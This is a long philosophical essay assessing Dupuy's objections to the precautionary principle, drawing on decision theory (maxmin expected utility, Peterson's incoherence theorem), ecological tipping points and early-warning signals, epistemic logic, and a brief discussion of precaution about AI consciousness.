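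### When the precaution is dangerous too

Considering only realistic dangers doesn't help when there are realistic dangers on both sides. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this the main objection to strong versions of the principle, which call for regulation as soon as something might endanger people or nature, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. In his view, these versions forbid the steps they require, because those steps also create dangers. *Au-delà du principe de précaution* (Sunstein 2010) gives several examples. A country that gives up nuclear power will probably burn more coal, which warms the climate. A ban on DDT protects birds but deprives poor countries of what seems to be the most effective weapon against malaria. Long trials keep unsafe drugs off the market but also delay useful ones for patients who may die waiting.

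Sunstein concludes that the precautionary principle cannot guide decisions. It seems to guide them only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They notice new risks more than familiar ones, and losses more than missed benefits, and they tend to assume that nature is benign.

The economist Alan Randall replied that this objection assumes that any risk triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. Most versions require a threat of serious damage, which excludes many side effects of regulation. The philosopher Daniel Steel examined supposed cases of excessive precaution and found that governments had often imposed no regulation, or only mild, easily reversed measures, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin. This is good evidence that precautions are usually less dangerous than the things they guard against,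 but it doesn't settle the cases of malaria or nuclear power, where many people could die with or without the precaution.

Steel's reconstruction, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), addresses cases where a precautionary rule also prohibits the precaution it recommends. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, quotes one version from the book, which requires phasing out or significantly restricting an activity if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it could lead to a catastrophe. Steel varies the version from case to case, first choosing a safety target and then the weakest standard of evidence that avoids the conflict. If the restriction could also lead to a catastrophe by a plausible mechanism, he raises the standard until only one of the two threats meets it.

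Steel's method answers Sunstein's objection as long as the evidence for one threat is better than for the other. It still uses likelihood, but only to rank threats, without assigning numbers. If the evidence is equally good for both threats, the method gives no guidance. Turner and Hartzell had also warned that if people demand too much evidence, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases they wanted it for.

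Dupuy asks what coefficient makes a measure proportionate, and Steel answers that there is none. A measure is proportionate if the version of the rule that calls for it doesn't also forbid it, and if no cheaper measure would satisfy the rule. This definition doesn't involve multiplying a harm by a probability, and it sets no upper limit on cost. The difficult choice is the safety target, which Steel leaves to whoever applies the method.

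Lauren Hartzell-Nichols, who wrote the 2004 paper with Derek Turner under the name Hartzell, later abandoned a general principle and proposed one for catastrophes alone. Its eight conditions specify what counts as a catastrophe, how much people must know about the threat, and which measures are appropriate. If a threat meets them, the responsible parties must take precautions suited to that threat. Decision-makers who follow her guidelines still assess how likely the harmful outcomes are under different scenarios.

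Sunstein has also proposed replacements for the precautionary principle. His 2005 anti-catastrophe principle covers potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. Under it, regulators should guard against the worst case but consider what they would lose by doing so. His 2010 article proposes "prudent precaution" for risks that nobody can establish with certainty. This rule requires regulators to balance costs and benefits, including the risks their own measures create, and to give special attention to irreversible and catastrophic harm. Dupuy's description of precaution as glorified cost-benefit analysis fits this second proposal very well.

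### More than one probability at a time

If there are realistic catastrophes on both sides, people have to compare how likely they are, but they can do this without settling on a single probability. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a theory now known as maxmin expected utility. In this theory, a decision-maker has a set of probabilities that she considers admissible. She works out the expected utility of each option under each of these probabilities, then chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.

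Under Savage's theory, the official who faced two camps of scientists averaged their estimates of the probability of losing 10,000, which were 1% and 0.01%. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, she judges a project by the lower of the two expected values that these estimates give. A project that brings in 60 has an expected value of −40 if the first camp is right and 59 if the second is, so she refuses it. Her neighbour with the well-studied hazard, who has only one probability, still approves.

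Risk and uncertainty therefore differ even in a one-off decision with no prospect of learning more. Two economists had described this difference in print twelve years before Dupuy's first talk. Their theory also accounts for Ellsberg's result. If the player allows for every possible mixture in urn B, her lowest chance of winning there is zero whichever colour she bets on, compared with one half for urn A.

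Stewart (2025) points out in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* that this rule connects maximin with ordinary decision theory. The rule gives the same answers as expected utility if the set contains only one probability, and becomes maximin if the set contains every possible probability. Between these extremes, it can decide cases where maximin cannot. Suppose that, in the table with three states, the technology is harmful with a probability between 1% and 5%, and the government will need it later with a probability of at most 0.1%. The lowest expected value is about −40 for proceeding and −3 for restricting, so the government should restrict.

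The difficulty is choosing the set of probabilities. If a third camp of scientists put the probability of the loss at 5%, the official would have to refuse any project that brought in less than 500, however small the camp was. She needs a standard for deciding which experts to include, and the most pessimistic of them will determine the result. Gardiner has the same problem with "realistic" outcomes, but here it concerns probabilities.

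To limit this pessimism, Stewart considers a two-step rule. The decision-maker first keeps only the options that are best under at least one admissible probability, then compares their lowest expected utilities. In the official's case, both options survive the first step, so the cautious second step settles the choice. The philosopher Paul Bartha and his colleagues reverse the order, avoiding catastrophe first and then maximising expected utility. Lara Buchak departs further from Dupuy, arguing in 2023 that people should pay more attention to the worse scenarios even when they know the exact probabilities. If she is right, precaution never depended on the distinction between risk and uncertainty, and Dupuy's account of how economists eliminated that distinction would not apply to her version.

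### Peterson's incoherence theorem

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that no reasonable version of the principle can serve as a rule for choosing between actions. He thought it could at most guide what people believe or how they set up a decision. His more general theorem combines four conditions, which he stated for comparisons of likelihood without exact numbers:

- **Precaution:** if two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, neither of them negligibly unlikely, and one option is sufficiently more likely to do so, the other is preferable.
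- **Dominance:** if an option is at least as good as another in every state of the world, the other is not preferable to it.
- **Total order:** people can rank all the options, and their ranking is transitive, so if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- **The Archimedean condition:** if a good outcome becomes less likely and a merely acceptable one more likely, some non-negligible reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome makes up for this exactly.

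Peterson proved that nobody can satisfy all four. An example that Boyer-Kassem adapts from Steel shows where they clash.

| | +10 | +5 | −5 | −10 (fatal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Option B | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

B makes both the best outcome and the fatal one less likely. Both options are worth zero on average, so the two changes balance exactly, as the Archimedean condition requires of some such changes. But if ten percentage points is a sufficient difference, the precaution condition makes B strictly better.

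The disputed condition is the Archimedean one. Boyer-Kassem observes that Peterson introduced it for this theorem, and that it is not part of standard decision theory or of what defenders of precaution had said. People who call an outcome fatal usually mean that no ordinary benefit could make up for it, but the condition assumes that such a benefit could. Steel also rejects the condition, because he sees no non-arbitrary way to say how much extra risk of catastrophe would exactly offset a given benefit.

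Stewart replies that the contradiction doesn't depend on exact offsetting or on the assumption that people can rank all options. He needs only the precaution condition and a single pair of options in which the option sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe is still acceptable. This makes the theorem stronger but less surprising, because one condition forbids a kind of choice that the other allows at least once. A defender of precaution can consistently reject every such choice, though that is a very demanding position.

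Boyer-Kassem separately objects that the precaution condition depends only on the most likely fatal outcome of each option. Suppose one way of repairing a nuclear leak kills the crew in a single scenario with a probability of 10%, while another kills them in ten scenarios of about 3% each. On his reading, Peterson's condition favours the second method, although it is about three times as likely to kill them. Stewart's version avoids this problem because it covers only options with a single fatal outcome and counts together all the states that lead to it.

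Peterson believed that no advocate of precaution could reasonably reject his precaution condition, but maximin violates it. If both options could lead to the same catastrophe, maximin treats them as equal, however much more likely one is to cause it. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a rule that ignores probabilities. Stefánsson (2018) proves stronger results of the same kind in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, but says they don't apply where people cannot compare any likelihoods, which he thinks almost never happens.

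Stefánsson's results are more troublesome for moderate versions. Most defenders of precaution accept some trade-offs, so they have to ignore either small differences in catastrophic risk or risks below some threshold. Suppose a regulator ignores differences smaller than one percentage point. She may approve ten changes in a row, each of which brings a benefit and adds half a point to the risk. Her preferences are then circular, because she prefers each new situation to the one before but also prefers the first to the last, since the risk has grown by five points. A threshold avoids this circularity, but the risks from several products may each fall below it and together exceed it. To prevent that, the regulator would have to assess everything she will ever consider at once, which is impossible. Steel accepts that he must give up some principles of standard decision theory, and uses Stefánsson's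 results as a guide to which ones.

### The principle or the French law?

Dupuy's first objection fits the French texts best. In *Principe de précaution et progrès scientifique*, Plaud (2010) defends the principle but finds that applying the Barnier law requires a "complex calculation". The authorities must weigh the degree of uncertainty, the gravity and irreversibility of the damage, and the cost of acting, including forgone benefits. Dupuy and Plaud agree that the law requires this, but Plaud takes it as a sign that the principle is rational, while Dupuy takes it as a sign that nothing has changed.

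The Environment Charter is less clear. Sunstein says its "proportionate" measures could mean measures whose costs are in keeping with their benefits, or measures that would eliminate any grave and irreversible damage that might occur, whatever the cost. He finds the first reading more sensible, and it is closer to what Dupuy criticizes. The European Commission's demand that measures match the plausibility of the risk is open to a similar criticism.

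Steel treats Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration as a rule about how to make decisions, which excludes any method that would lead to inaction because of uncertainty. Cost-benefit analysis needs probabilities, so this rule excludes it where there are no reliable ones. On this reading, the best-known version of the precautionary principle forbids the method that Dupuy thinks it conceals. The reference to "cost-effective" measures is consistent with this reading, because Steel also asks for the cheapest measure that meets the target.

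Dupuy's first objection is therefore a criticism of a legal form and the economics behind it, but doesn't refute precaution as such. He is right to the extent that every workable rule needs some judgment of likelihood, if only to exclude fantasies. Pure maximin needs none, but he could hardly object to it as a form of calculation, since he and Grinbaum accept Jonas's demand that people attend to the worst case. A better objection is that even maximin requires a list of the possible outcomes. Boyer-Kassem quotes two writers on precaution, Andy Stirling and David Gee, who give the ozone hole and the human form of mad cow disease as examples of harms that took people by surprise.

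## Uncertainty that research cannot remove

Dupuy's second objection is that the precautionary principle treats permanent uncertainty as temporary. The Barnier law refers to the scientific knowledge of the day, which suggests that scientists could supply the missing certainty later, and Dupuy expects any precautionary policy to include an order to continue research. He thinks no amount of research will remove the uncertainty about the new threats. If he is right, an official who waits for a study before approving a project won't get the certainty they are waiting for. Treich's distinction between precaution and prevention would also fail for these threats, because it relies on people expecting to learn more.

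Dupuy argues that people can fail to know something for two reasons, the state of their knowledge and their finitude. Research may change the state of their knowledge, but not their finitude, which is part of being human. He therefore does not class all uncertainty as epistemic, meaning due to what the knower lacks. A falling die obeys the laws of physics, so the infinitely powerful calculator that the mathematician Laplace imagined could predict which face will come up. Dupuy still calls the uncertainty about the die objective, because no person will ever measure and calculate a throw well enough to predict it.

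Dupuy thinks the new threats are objectively uncertain, like the roll of a die, but not random, because each catastrophe is a singular event. Nobody can run the climate a thousand times and count the disasters. Dupuy and Grinbaum call this kind of risk "a monster from the standpoint of classic distinctions". Dupuy gives three arguments that the uncertainty is objective, based on ecosystems, technical systems and future knowledge.

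### Tipping points

Ecosystems can absorb a great deal of damage and recover. Past a certain threshold, however, they may collapse or turn into something quite different, much as water suddenly turns to ice. The simplest equation that behaves like this is

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here x could stand for the cloudiness of a lake and r for the pressure on it, such as fertiliser washing in from farms, both on arbitrary scales. The lake stops changing when r = x³ − x. If r is 0, this happens when x is −1, 0 or 1. The states at −1 (clear) and 1 (cloudy) are stable, so the lake returns to them after a small disturbance. The state at 0 is unstable, so even the slightest push sends the lake towards one of the others.

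As r rises, the clear state and the unstable one move towards each other. They meet and vanish at x = −1/√3, when r is 2/√27, or about 0.385. Raising r from 0 to 0.38 moves the lake only from −1 to −0.63, but raising it by another 0.01 moves the lake to 1.16. The clear water returns only when r falls below −0.385, where the cloudy state vanishes, so reducing r to 0.38 isn't enough.

Dupuy and Grinbaum rightly distinguish this from chaos, in which a tiny error about the starting point grows until the forecast is useless. A tipping point needs no such error. But they also present tipping points as a reason why uncertainty is "not amenable to the concept of probability", which doesn't follow. Anyone who knows the equation and the value of r knows exactly when the lake will tip. The uncertainty arises because people don't know them, and that gap in knowledge may be hard to fill. Dupuy and Grinbaum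 themselves say that nobody can rule out a catastrophe when a system is "not fully specified or fully known".

People can also assign probabilities to the position of a threshold. Suppose an official thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6. If r is 0.2, raising it by 0.01 has a 2.5% chance of tipping the lake. If r has reached 0.5 without tipping the lake, the same increase has a 10% chance.

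Dupuy says cost-benefit analysis is useless far from the threshold, because there is no damage to weigh, and derisory close to it, because all that matters then is not to cross. His objection holds for an analyst who counts only the damage so far. But suppose an official takes one step at a time and also counts the possible loss from tipping. If each step brings a gain of 50 and tipping would bring a loss of 1,000, she should continue until r is about 0.4 and then stop, because of a threshold that she hasn't seen and that may not exist.

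Dupuy's better argument is that people may find the threshold only by crossing it. He says that an ecosystem's alarm lights come on only when it is too late, and that any engineer who copied this feature would be dismissed at once. He and Grinbaum quote a report for the Pentagon, which newspapers publicised in 2004, warning that a climate disaster could start tomorrow and that people would not know for another five years. Whether the alarms really come too late is an empirical question, and scientists have studied it a good deal since.

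### Whether the alarms come too late

In theory they don't have to. As the lake approaches its tipping point, it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, which scientists call critical slowing down. In the equation above, a disturbance of the clear state shrinks at the rate 3x² − 1, which falls to zero at the threshold. If small random disturbances keep hitting the lake, its state also becomes more like its state a moment earlier, and its fluctuations grow because old disturbances are still there when new ones arrive.

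| r | Clear state | Recovery rate | Correlation with the state one unit of time earlier | Variance, compared with r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | 1.32 | 0.27 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 2.3 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 10.5 |

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) collects evidence that real systems behave this way. One study of the distant past found that correlation had risen before all eight abrupt climate changes it examined. The brain's electrical activity can become more variable minutes before an epileptic seizure. Because these signs appear in very different systems, people might be able to use them without understanding the mechanism or having seen the same system tip before. That would answer Dupuy, but the climate researchers already knew that a shift had occurred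 when they looked for the signs.

Two years later, *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reported a test on a whole lake. Researchers gradually added top predators over three years to destabilise the lake's food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. The warning signs appeared more than a year before the shift was complete, but after the food web had begun reorganising itself. The experiment shows that people can detect a shift under way, but it doesn't necessarily show that they can detect it in time to stop it.

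Lenton (2011) distinguishes several grades of early warning, from knowing that an event could happen, to judging that it is becoming more likely, to forecasting when it will happen. Scheffer and colleagues hoped to detect when a shift was becoming more likely, but said its timing remains hard to predict, partly because a disturbance will often tip a system before it reaches the threshold. When r is 0.38, for example, a disturbance has to move the lake only about 0.11 from its clear state to push it past the unstable state and tip it.

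Some shifts give no such warning. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) distinguishes three ways a system can tip. It can lose its stable state, conditions can change too fast for it to keep up, or a large random shock can push it into another state. Critical slowing down is a sign of the first. Even there, researchers can choose measurements and filters that detect past shifts accurately and still get false alarms or miss the next shift. When one system tips another, people can sometimes foresee the first collapse but not the second.

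The signs can also stay hidden until very late. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, point out that an instrument may measure a mixture of the quantity that is losing stability and others that are not. Suppose the unrelated fluctuations have ten times the variance that the lake has at r = 0. An alarm set to ring when the variance has risen by 50% would ring at about r = 0.20 if the instrument measured the lake alone, but not until about r = 0.37 if it measured the mixture. Anyone who overlooks the mixture will think the threshold is further away than it is. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that the absence of warning signs does not show that a system is safe.

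The review *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that the usual signs can also be false alarms, appearing when no tipping point is near. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, found this in a study of ten beehives in northern Italy. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every twenty minutes. Five hives suffered from a parasitic mite and collapsed, while beekeepers treated the other five, which survived.

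Proverbio and colleagues scored each sign by how well it separated the two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Variance scored 0.32 with daily averages and 0.53 with the full data, and correlation scored 0.48 and 0.38. Average temperature did best, with 0.57 and 0.66. They then chose the alarm threshold for average temperature that worked best in the same data. With daily averages, the alarm did not go off in two of the hives that collapsed, and with the full data it went off in all ten. Ten hives is a small sample, but simulations gave similar results. Reliable signs took about 1,600 days to appear, so a year of records was too short.

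Dupuy's remark about the alarm lights is therefore too strong as a general law, since warning signs can begin well before the threshold, but he was right to doubt that people can count on them. A beekeeper may still find a poor alarm useful because treating a healthy hive costs little, but such an alarm is much less useful when the remedy is to transform an economy.

However, most of these failures are not cases of objective uncertainty. Longer records and better instruments would fix some of them. A shock that comes without warning resembles the die, but that makes it random, and Dupuy needs a kind of uncertainty that is neither randomness nor a gap in knowledge.

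### Feedback and future knowledge

Dupuy's argument about technical systems concerns positive feedback, in which a change leads to more of the same change. A small accident early in a technology's life may grow until it sets the technology's whole direction. That direction looks like destiny to people inside the system, although it could easily have been different. Dupuy concludes that this kind of history is unpredictable in principle.

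Dupuy's later article for the *Annales des Mines*, *Penser les évènements extrêmes* (2010), uses an illustration from the sociologist Vilfredo Pareto. Ten thousand tokens rain down on a hundred cups. If they fall independently, most cups end up with about a hundred. If fuller cups attract more tokens, a few cups end up with enormous numbers. People can predict roughly how many cups will be that full, but not which ones. Feedback therefore makes the number of tokens in any one cup unpredictable but still leaves a probability distribution.

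Dupuy accepts this in 2010. He describes extreme events, including floods, volcanic eruptions and financial crashes, as random, and represents them with a probability distribution. This is hard to reconcile with his statement in 2003 that the new threats are not random. He could reply that there are a hundred cups and only one world economy, but then his argument would rest entirely on the event being unique, and feedback would add little.

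Dupuy argues that, as a matter of logic, nobody can predict today exactly what people will discover in ten years, because anyone who could would have discovered it already. His example is a financial bubble. If traders learned that prices would crash on Friday, they would sell as soon as they heard, and the crash would come at once. Publishing a forecast of the date would therefore make it wrong, however good the economists were. Scheffer and colleagues similarly observe that once people discover a pattern in a market, they trade on it until it disappears.

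This is Dupuy's most convincing example of uncertainty that research cannot remove, but it rules out only a public prediction of a crash's exact date. Suppose everyone believes there is a 2% chance each month of a crash that halves prices. Traders will still hold their shares if prices rise by a little over 1% in the months without a crash, because the gains make up for the risk. They can all know the probability without setting off the crash. People can likewise expect a better battery within ten years without knowing how to build it.

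Dupuy's 2010 account of bubbles also relies on probabilities. He borrows a fable from the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot about a sailor crossing a body of water in thick fog. It may be a pond or an ocean, and the longer he sails, the larger he should think it is. If the average of all sizes above a given size is always 1.3 times that size, he should expect three more days after ten days at sea and thirty more after a hundred. He thinks he is furthest from the shore just before he sees it. Dupuy infers that people in a bubble ought to be certain that they will be surprised. The point is clever, but the sailor's surprise follows from a probability distribution he knows.

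The argument also applies only to events that depend on what people will know. It gives no reason to doubt a calculation of how much a given quantity of carbon dioxide will warm the planet. Dupuy and Grinbaum put the warming by 2100 at between 1.5 and 6 °C, and attribute half of that uncertainty to future policy. The argument may apply to that half, but the rest is uncertainty about ordinary physics, which researchers can reduce.

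### The observer inside the system

In their joint papers, Dupuy and Grinbaum also use a theorem by the philosopher of science Thomas Breuer. In *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995), Breuer proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not chance affects how the system develops.

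An observer measures something by ending up in a state that records the result, such as a pointer at a certain mark. Because the whole system includes more than the observer, it can be in different states while the observer is in the same one. The observer's record is then the same in each case, so the observer cannot use it to tell those states apart. Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, uses a different argument to reach the related result that every observer has some definite properties it cannot observe perfectly in itself.

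Dupuy and Grinbaum argue that society cannot know the state of the global ecosystem with certainty or predict its complete future, because society is part of that ecosystem and influences it. In their 2004 paper on nanotechnology, they write that one can "prove mathematically" that society cannot know with certainty where technological progress will take it.

Breuer's theorem supports the claim that no society can have a complete and exact description of a world that includes it, but no government needs one. A weather service is part of the planet it observes and will never record the position of every molecule, yet it can say that it will probably rain tomorrow. The theorem doesn't limit approximate knowledge, or knowledge of any particular quantity outside the observer, such as the temperature of the sea. It also concerns present states, so applying it to forecasts requires further premises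 about how exactly the starting state must be known.

A society isn't a single observer, either. Its members can study one another, as auditors and historians do, and each can see things that the others miss about themselves. Breuer's theorem also applies to well-understood hazards, since an insurer who counts house fires is inside the world too, so it can't show that the new threats involve a special kind of uncertainty. Dupuy and Grinbaum need the separate point that forecasts change what people do, which doesn't depend on the theorem.

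### Probabilities for events that happen only once

A follower of Savage would say that people can still assign probabilities. The official can use her bets on the urn to find her probability that an ocean current will collapse, just as she did for the new organism, even if the current has never collapsed.

Whether an event is singular also depends partly on how we describe it. The fire that may break out next Tuesday in one particular house is unique, and an insurer can calculate its probability only by treating it as one house fire among many. Someone could similarly group a future change in the climate with the eight abrupt changes in the past. That group would be small, and the comparison would be doubtful because no industrial society caused the earlier changes, but the case differs from house fires in degree, not in kind.

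Dupuy answers that the uncertainty about the new threats comes from human finitude, not from the state of anyone's knowledge. But the uncertainty in his own example of the die also comes from human finitude, and everyone gives each face a probability of one in six. He has shown that some uncertainty is permanent, but people can still assign probabilities when it is.

Nobody can check a probability assigned to a singular event. Suppose one official thinks a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening this century and another thinks the chance is one in a million. Both can be coherent, and a century without a catastrophe would not much surprise either of them. An insurer who misjudged the risk of house fires by the same factor of ten thousand would learn of the mistake from next year's claims. Scheffer and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty when they call the climate and the ocean circulation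 singular systems, which give people little opportunity to learn from similar shifts.

This justifies much of Dupuy's distrust of calculation, but it doesn't require a new category of uncertainty. It is a good reason to consider a range of probabilities instead of one, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory. If the new prudence should rest on the size of the stakes, as Dupuy wrote in 2010, the kind of uncertainty should hardly matter.

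Dupuy also argues that uncertainty can't all be epistemic because learning more sometimes makes decision-makers less certain, as they discover complications they hadn't suspected. He says this would be inconceivable if uncertainty were only a lack of knowledge, but it happens even in simple cases where a lack of knowledge is the only source of uncertainty. Suppose an official gives a chemical a 5% chance of being harmful. A test detects 90% of harmful chemicals but also wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If the test flags this chemical, the probability of harm rises to about 49%, so the official has learned something but is much less sure whether the chemical is harmful.

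If her list of possibilities was complete, a test like this still reduces her uncertainty on average. Dupuy's hidden complications are possibilities that weren't on the list, and standard theory doesn't account for discovering those. This is the sound part of his argument, and it leads to a further objection to precaution.

### Not knowing that one does not know

The precautionary principle applies when there is a lack of certainty. Dupuy argues that officials must therefore know they are uncertain in order to follow it, but that they may not know this. He compares their situation to the eye's blind spot, which people don't notice because the brain conceals it. When the uncertainty is itself uncertain, he says, nobody can tell whether the conditions for applying the principle hold, so the principle invalidates itself when applied to itself.

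Dupuy and Grinbaum trace the assumption to an axiom of epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge. Under this axiom, people who don't know that something is true always know that they don't know it. Logicians call it negative introspection and write it as ¬Kp → K¬Kp, where p is any statement, K means "I know that" and ¬ means "not". Some systems include it, such as the one behind the standard economic model of information, but many epistemologists reject it. Jaakko Hintikka, who founded epistemic logic with *Knowledge and Belief* in 1962, left it out of his system.

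A false belief is enough to refute the axiom. A chemist in 1950 might have been convinced that the gases in refrigerators were harmless to the atmosphere. She didn't know this, because it was false and nobody can know something false. But she thought she knew it, so she didn't know that she didn't. The axiom also fails for things a person has never thought of. Someone who has never heard of the ozone layer doesn't know whether a gas destroys it, and doesn't know that he doesn't know.

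Dupuy is therefore right that people can be ignorant of their own ignorance. But precaution doesn't need the axiom that people always know what they don't know. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration forbids states to use a lack of full certainty as a reason for postponing measures. If nobody suspects a threat, nobody gives that reason, so the principle doesn't apply. Similarly, a rule that people should open the windows when they smell gas doesn't contradict itself just because some gases have no smell. People need other protection from those gases.

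The principle doesn't depend entirely on introspection, either. Outsiders can inspect the scientific knowledge to which the Barnier law refers, and they can look for tests that nobody has done without having imagined the danger those tests might reveal. In 1950, another chemist could have asked whether anyone had tested what the gases did at high altitude, and found that nobody had.

Applying the principle to itself doesn't have the result Dupuy describes. Suppose officials suspect a grave threat but aren't sure whether the science is certain. They then lack full certainty, so the principle's condition is met. If they also aren't sure whether the threat is grave enough, and apply precaution to that doubt too, they will take measures anyway. They then risk applying the principle too widely, which is closer to Sunstein's complaint than to Dupuy's.

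A recent argument about conscious machines is similar to Dupuy's but harder to answer. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) considers the proposal that people should take precautions for the welfare of any AI system with a significant probability of being sentient, meaning that it has experiences that feel good or bad. The proposal requires a threshold for what probability counts as significant. But researchers disagree about what would count as a sign of consciousness and whether the signs they use for animals apply to machines, so any estimate has a wide margin of error. If the threshold were 10% and the estimate ran from 1% to 40%, nobody could say with confidence whether precautions were required.

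McClelland finds the same problem in a stricter rule against building any system whose consciousness is uncertain. Some people are confident that current language models are not conscious, while others think it is an open question, so they disagree about which systems count as uncertain. Both groups know that there is a question and disagree about how uncertain they ought to be, so the problem does not involve a failure of negative introspection.

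McClelland doubts that more research will settle this, because scientists cannot explain why any physical process should be accompanied by experience at all. That would be a clear case of the lasting uncertainty Dupuy has in mind, even though it involves no tipping points or feedback. But the margin of error is less damaging than McClelland suggests. Officials could average the estimates, as Savage would, or act on the highest credible one, and either rule gives an answer. But they couldn't show someone who prefers a different estimate that theirs is right.

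McClelland proposes investigating instead whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. A system without such states cannot suffer even if it is conscious, so developers can go ahead. If it has them, developers should not build it. The question is difficult, but he expects research to make progress on it. People who cannot find out where a threshold lies may still be able to find out that they are far from it, which is enough for many decisions.

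## Knowing about a catastrophe without believing in it

Dupuy's first two objections concern what people can know and how they use it, but the one he calls the most important would apply even if they knew everything they needed to. In his 2003 article, he argues that people fail to act because they find it impossible to believe that the worst will happen, and that the precautionary principle is mistaken in treating uncertainty, scientific or otherwise, as the obstacle. Before anyone had thought of precaution, he argues, governments should have been practising prevention, but they waited for each catastrophe to happen before acting.

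If he is right, neither more research nor a better rule for choosing under uncertainty would help much. But two years later, Dupuy and Grinbaum made the more careful claim that the obstacle is "not just" uncertainty, and that disbelief is an "equally, if not more, important component". They also accepted that people sometimes see a catastrophe coming and adjust. This version is easier to defend, but it is a weaker objection to the precautionary principle, which would still be useful if it removed only one of the two obstacles.

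### What it means to know without believing

Dupuy and Grinbaum claim, as a point of logic, that a person can know something is true and still not believe it. Most philosophers deny this because they think of knowledge as a kind of belief that is true and well supported. Epistemic logic usually includes the axiom Kp → Bp, which means "if I know that p, then I believe that p".

The disagreement is partly about words. A smoker can recite the death rates from lung cancer and carry on smoking. Dupuy would say that the smoker knows the danger but doesn't believe in it, while most philosophers would say that he believes in it but that the belief doesn't change what he does. Elsewhere in their paper, Dupuy and Grinbaum describe the problem as knowledge that fails to become "beliefs (convictions)" on which people act, so by belief they mean something like a conviction strong enough to change behaviour.

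Defining belief as whatever makes people act would make it impossible to test the claim that people fail to act because they do not believe, since inaction would always count as disbelief. A mayor who fully expected a flood but ignored it because a developer had paid him would count as an unbeliever. Testing the claim requires some sign of belief other than the action it is supposed to explain, such as what people say in private, how they would bet, or whether the mayor quietly moves his own family uphill.

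### Bergson in August 1914

Dupuy takes his best description of the gap between knowing and believing from the French philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled learning on 4 August 1914 that Germany had declared war on France. Until then, war had seemed to him both probable and impossible, which he admitted was contradictory. When it came, he was distressed but also felt a kind of admiration for how easily something so enormous had passed from the abstract into the concrete.

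Dupuy concludes that people think a catastrophe is possible only once it has happened. Afterwards it quickly comes to seem normal. This makes prevention hard to justify at any time. People need to believe in the catastrophe before it happens, but if they prevent it, it goes on seeming impossible and their efforts look wasted.

The point about wasted efforts is good, and it doesn't depend on Bergson's psychology. Programmers spent years repairing software that might have failed on 1 January 2000. Very little failed, and people have argued ever since about whether the programmers averted a disaster or wasted a lot of money. A politician who expects such a reception has a reason to neglect prevention, whatever she believes about the danger.

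Bergson's memory is weaker evidence that disbelief stops people from acting. He was a philosopher with no say in whether France went to war. The generals and ministers who made that decision had planned for war for years and mobilised partly because they expected the other side to do so, so their belief in the catastrophe helped to bring it about. "Probable and impossible" may also be less contradictory than it sounds, since someone can judge that a war is more likely than not and still be unable to imagine living through it.

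### Fleming's inverse principle

Dupuy also relies on an idea that is easier to test, the "inverse principle of risk evaluation" that the English researcher David Fleming proposed in 1996. It holds that a community's readiness to admit a risk depends on how far it thinks solutions exist. Fleming thought people look for a remedy first and then assess the danger. Dupuy applies this to economic growth. He argues that people don't believe the catastrophe is ahead of them because giving up what they have learned to call progress would have such vast consequences.

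Fleming's principle predicts that people will accept the evidence for a danger more readily when somebody finds a cheap remedy, even though the remedy doesn't change the evidence. Self-interest alone doesn't predict this, because a selfish person can admit that a danger is real and still refuse to pay for the remedy.

Dupuy's own examples often look more like refusal to act than disbelief. In the 2003 article, he says the Americans are at least frank in their cynicism, since they won't give up their way of life for anything in the world. He says European governments promise to respect the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, but avoid telling voters that it is a tiny first step or what the next steps will cost. Neither seems to have trouble believing in global warming. He also says politicians cannot look more than five years ahead.

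Dupuy gives another example in his 2004 preface on nanotechnology, where he observes that the first risk named in every official report is not being in the race. Governments are terrified of losing an industrial and military competition on which jobs and defence will depend. Such a government might be convinced that the technology is dangerous and develop it anyway, because its rivals would go ahead without it.

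### Gambles and medical tests

Dupuy and Grinbaum support their account with well-known experiments. In the first, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between a safer and a riskier gamble, and presented the choice in three ways.

| How the choice was presented | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| A single stage | $30 for sure (78% chose this) | 80% chance of $45 (22%) |
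| Two stages, with a 75% chance of going home with nothing after the first | $30 for sure in the second stage (74%) | 80% chance of $45 in the second stage (26%) |
| A single stage with longer odds | 25% chance of $30 (42%) | 20% chance of $45 (58%) |

People had to choose before the two-stage game started. They had only a 25% chance of reaching the second stage, so the "sure" $30 was a 25% chance of $30, and the alternative was a 20% chance of $45. These are the same odds as in the last row, yet most people chose the $30 option in the two-stage game and the $45 option in the last row. Tversky and Kahneman called this the pseudo-certainty effect. People give a prize the special value they give to a certain one, even when it depends on something that probably won't happen.

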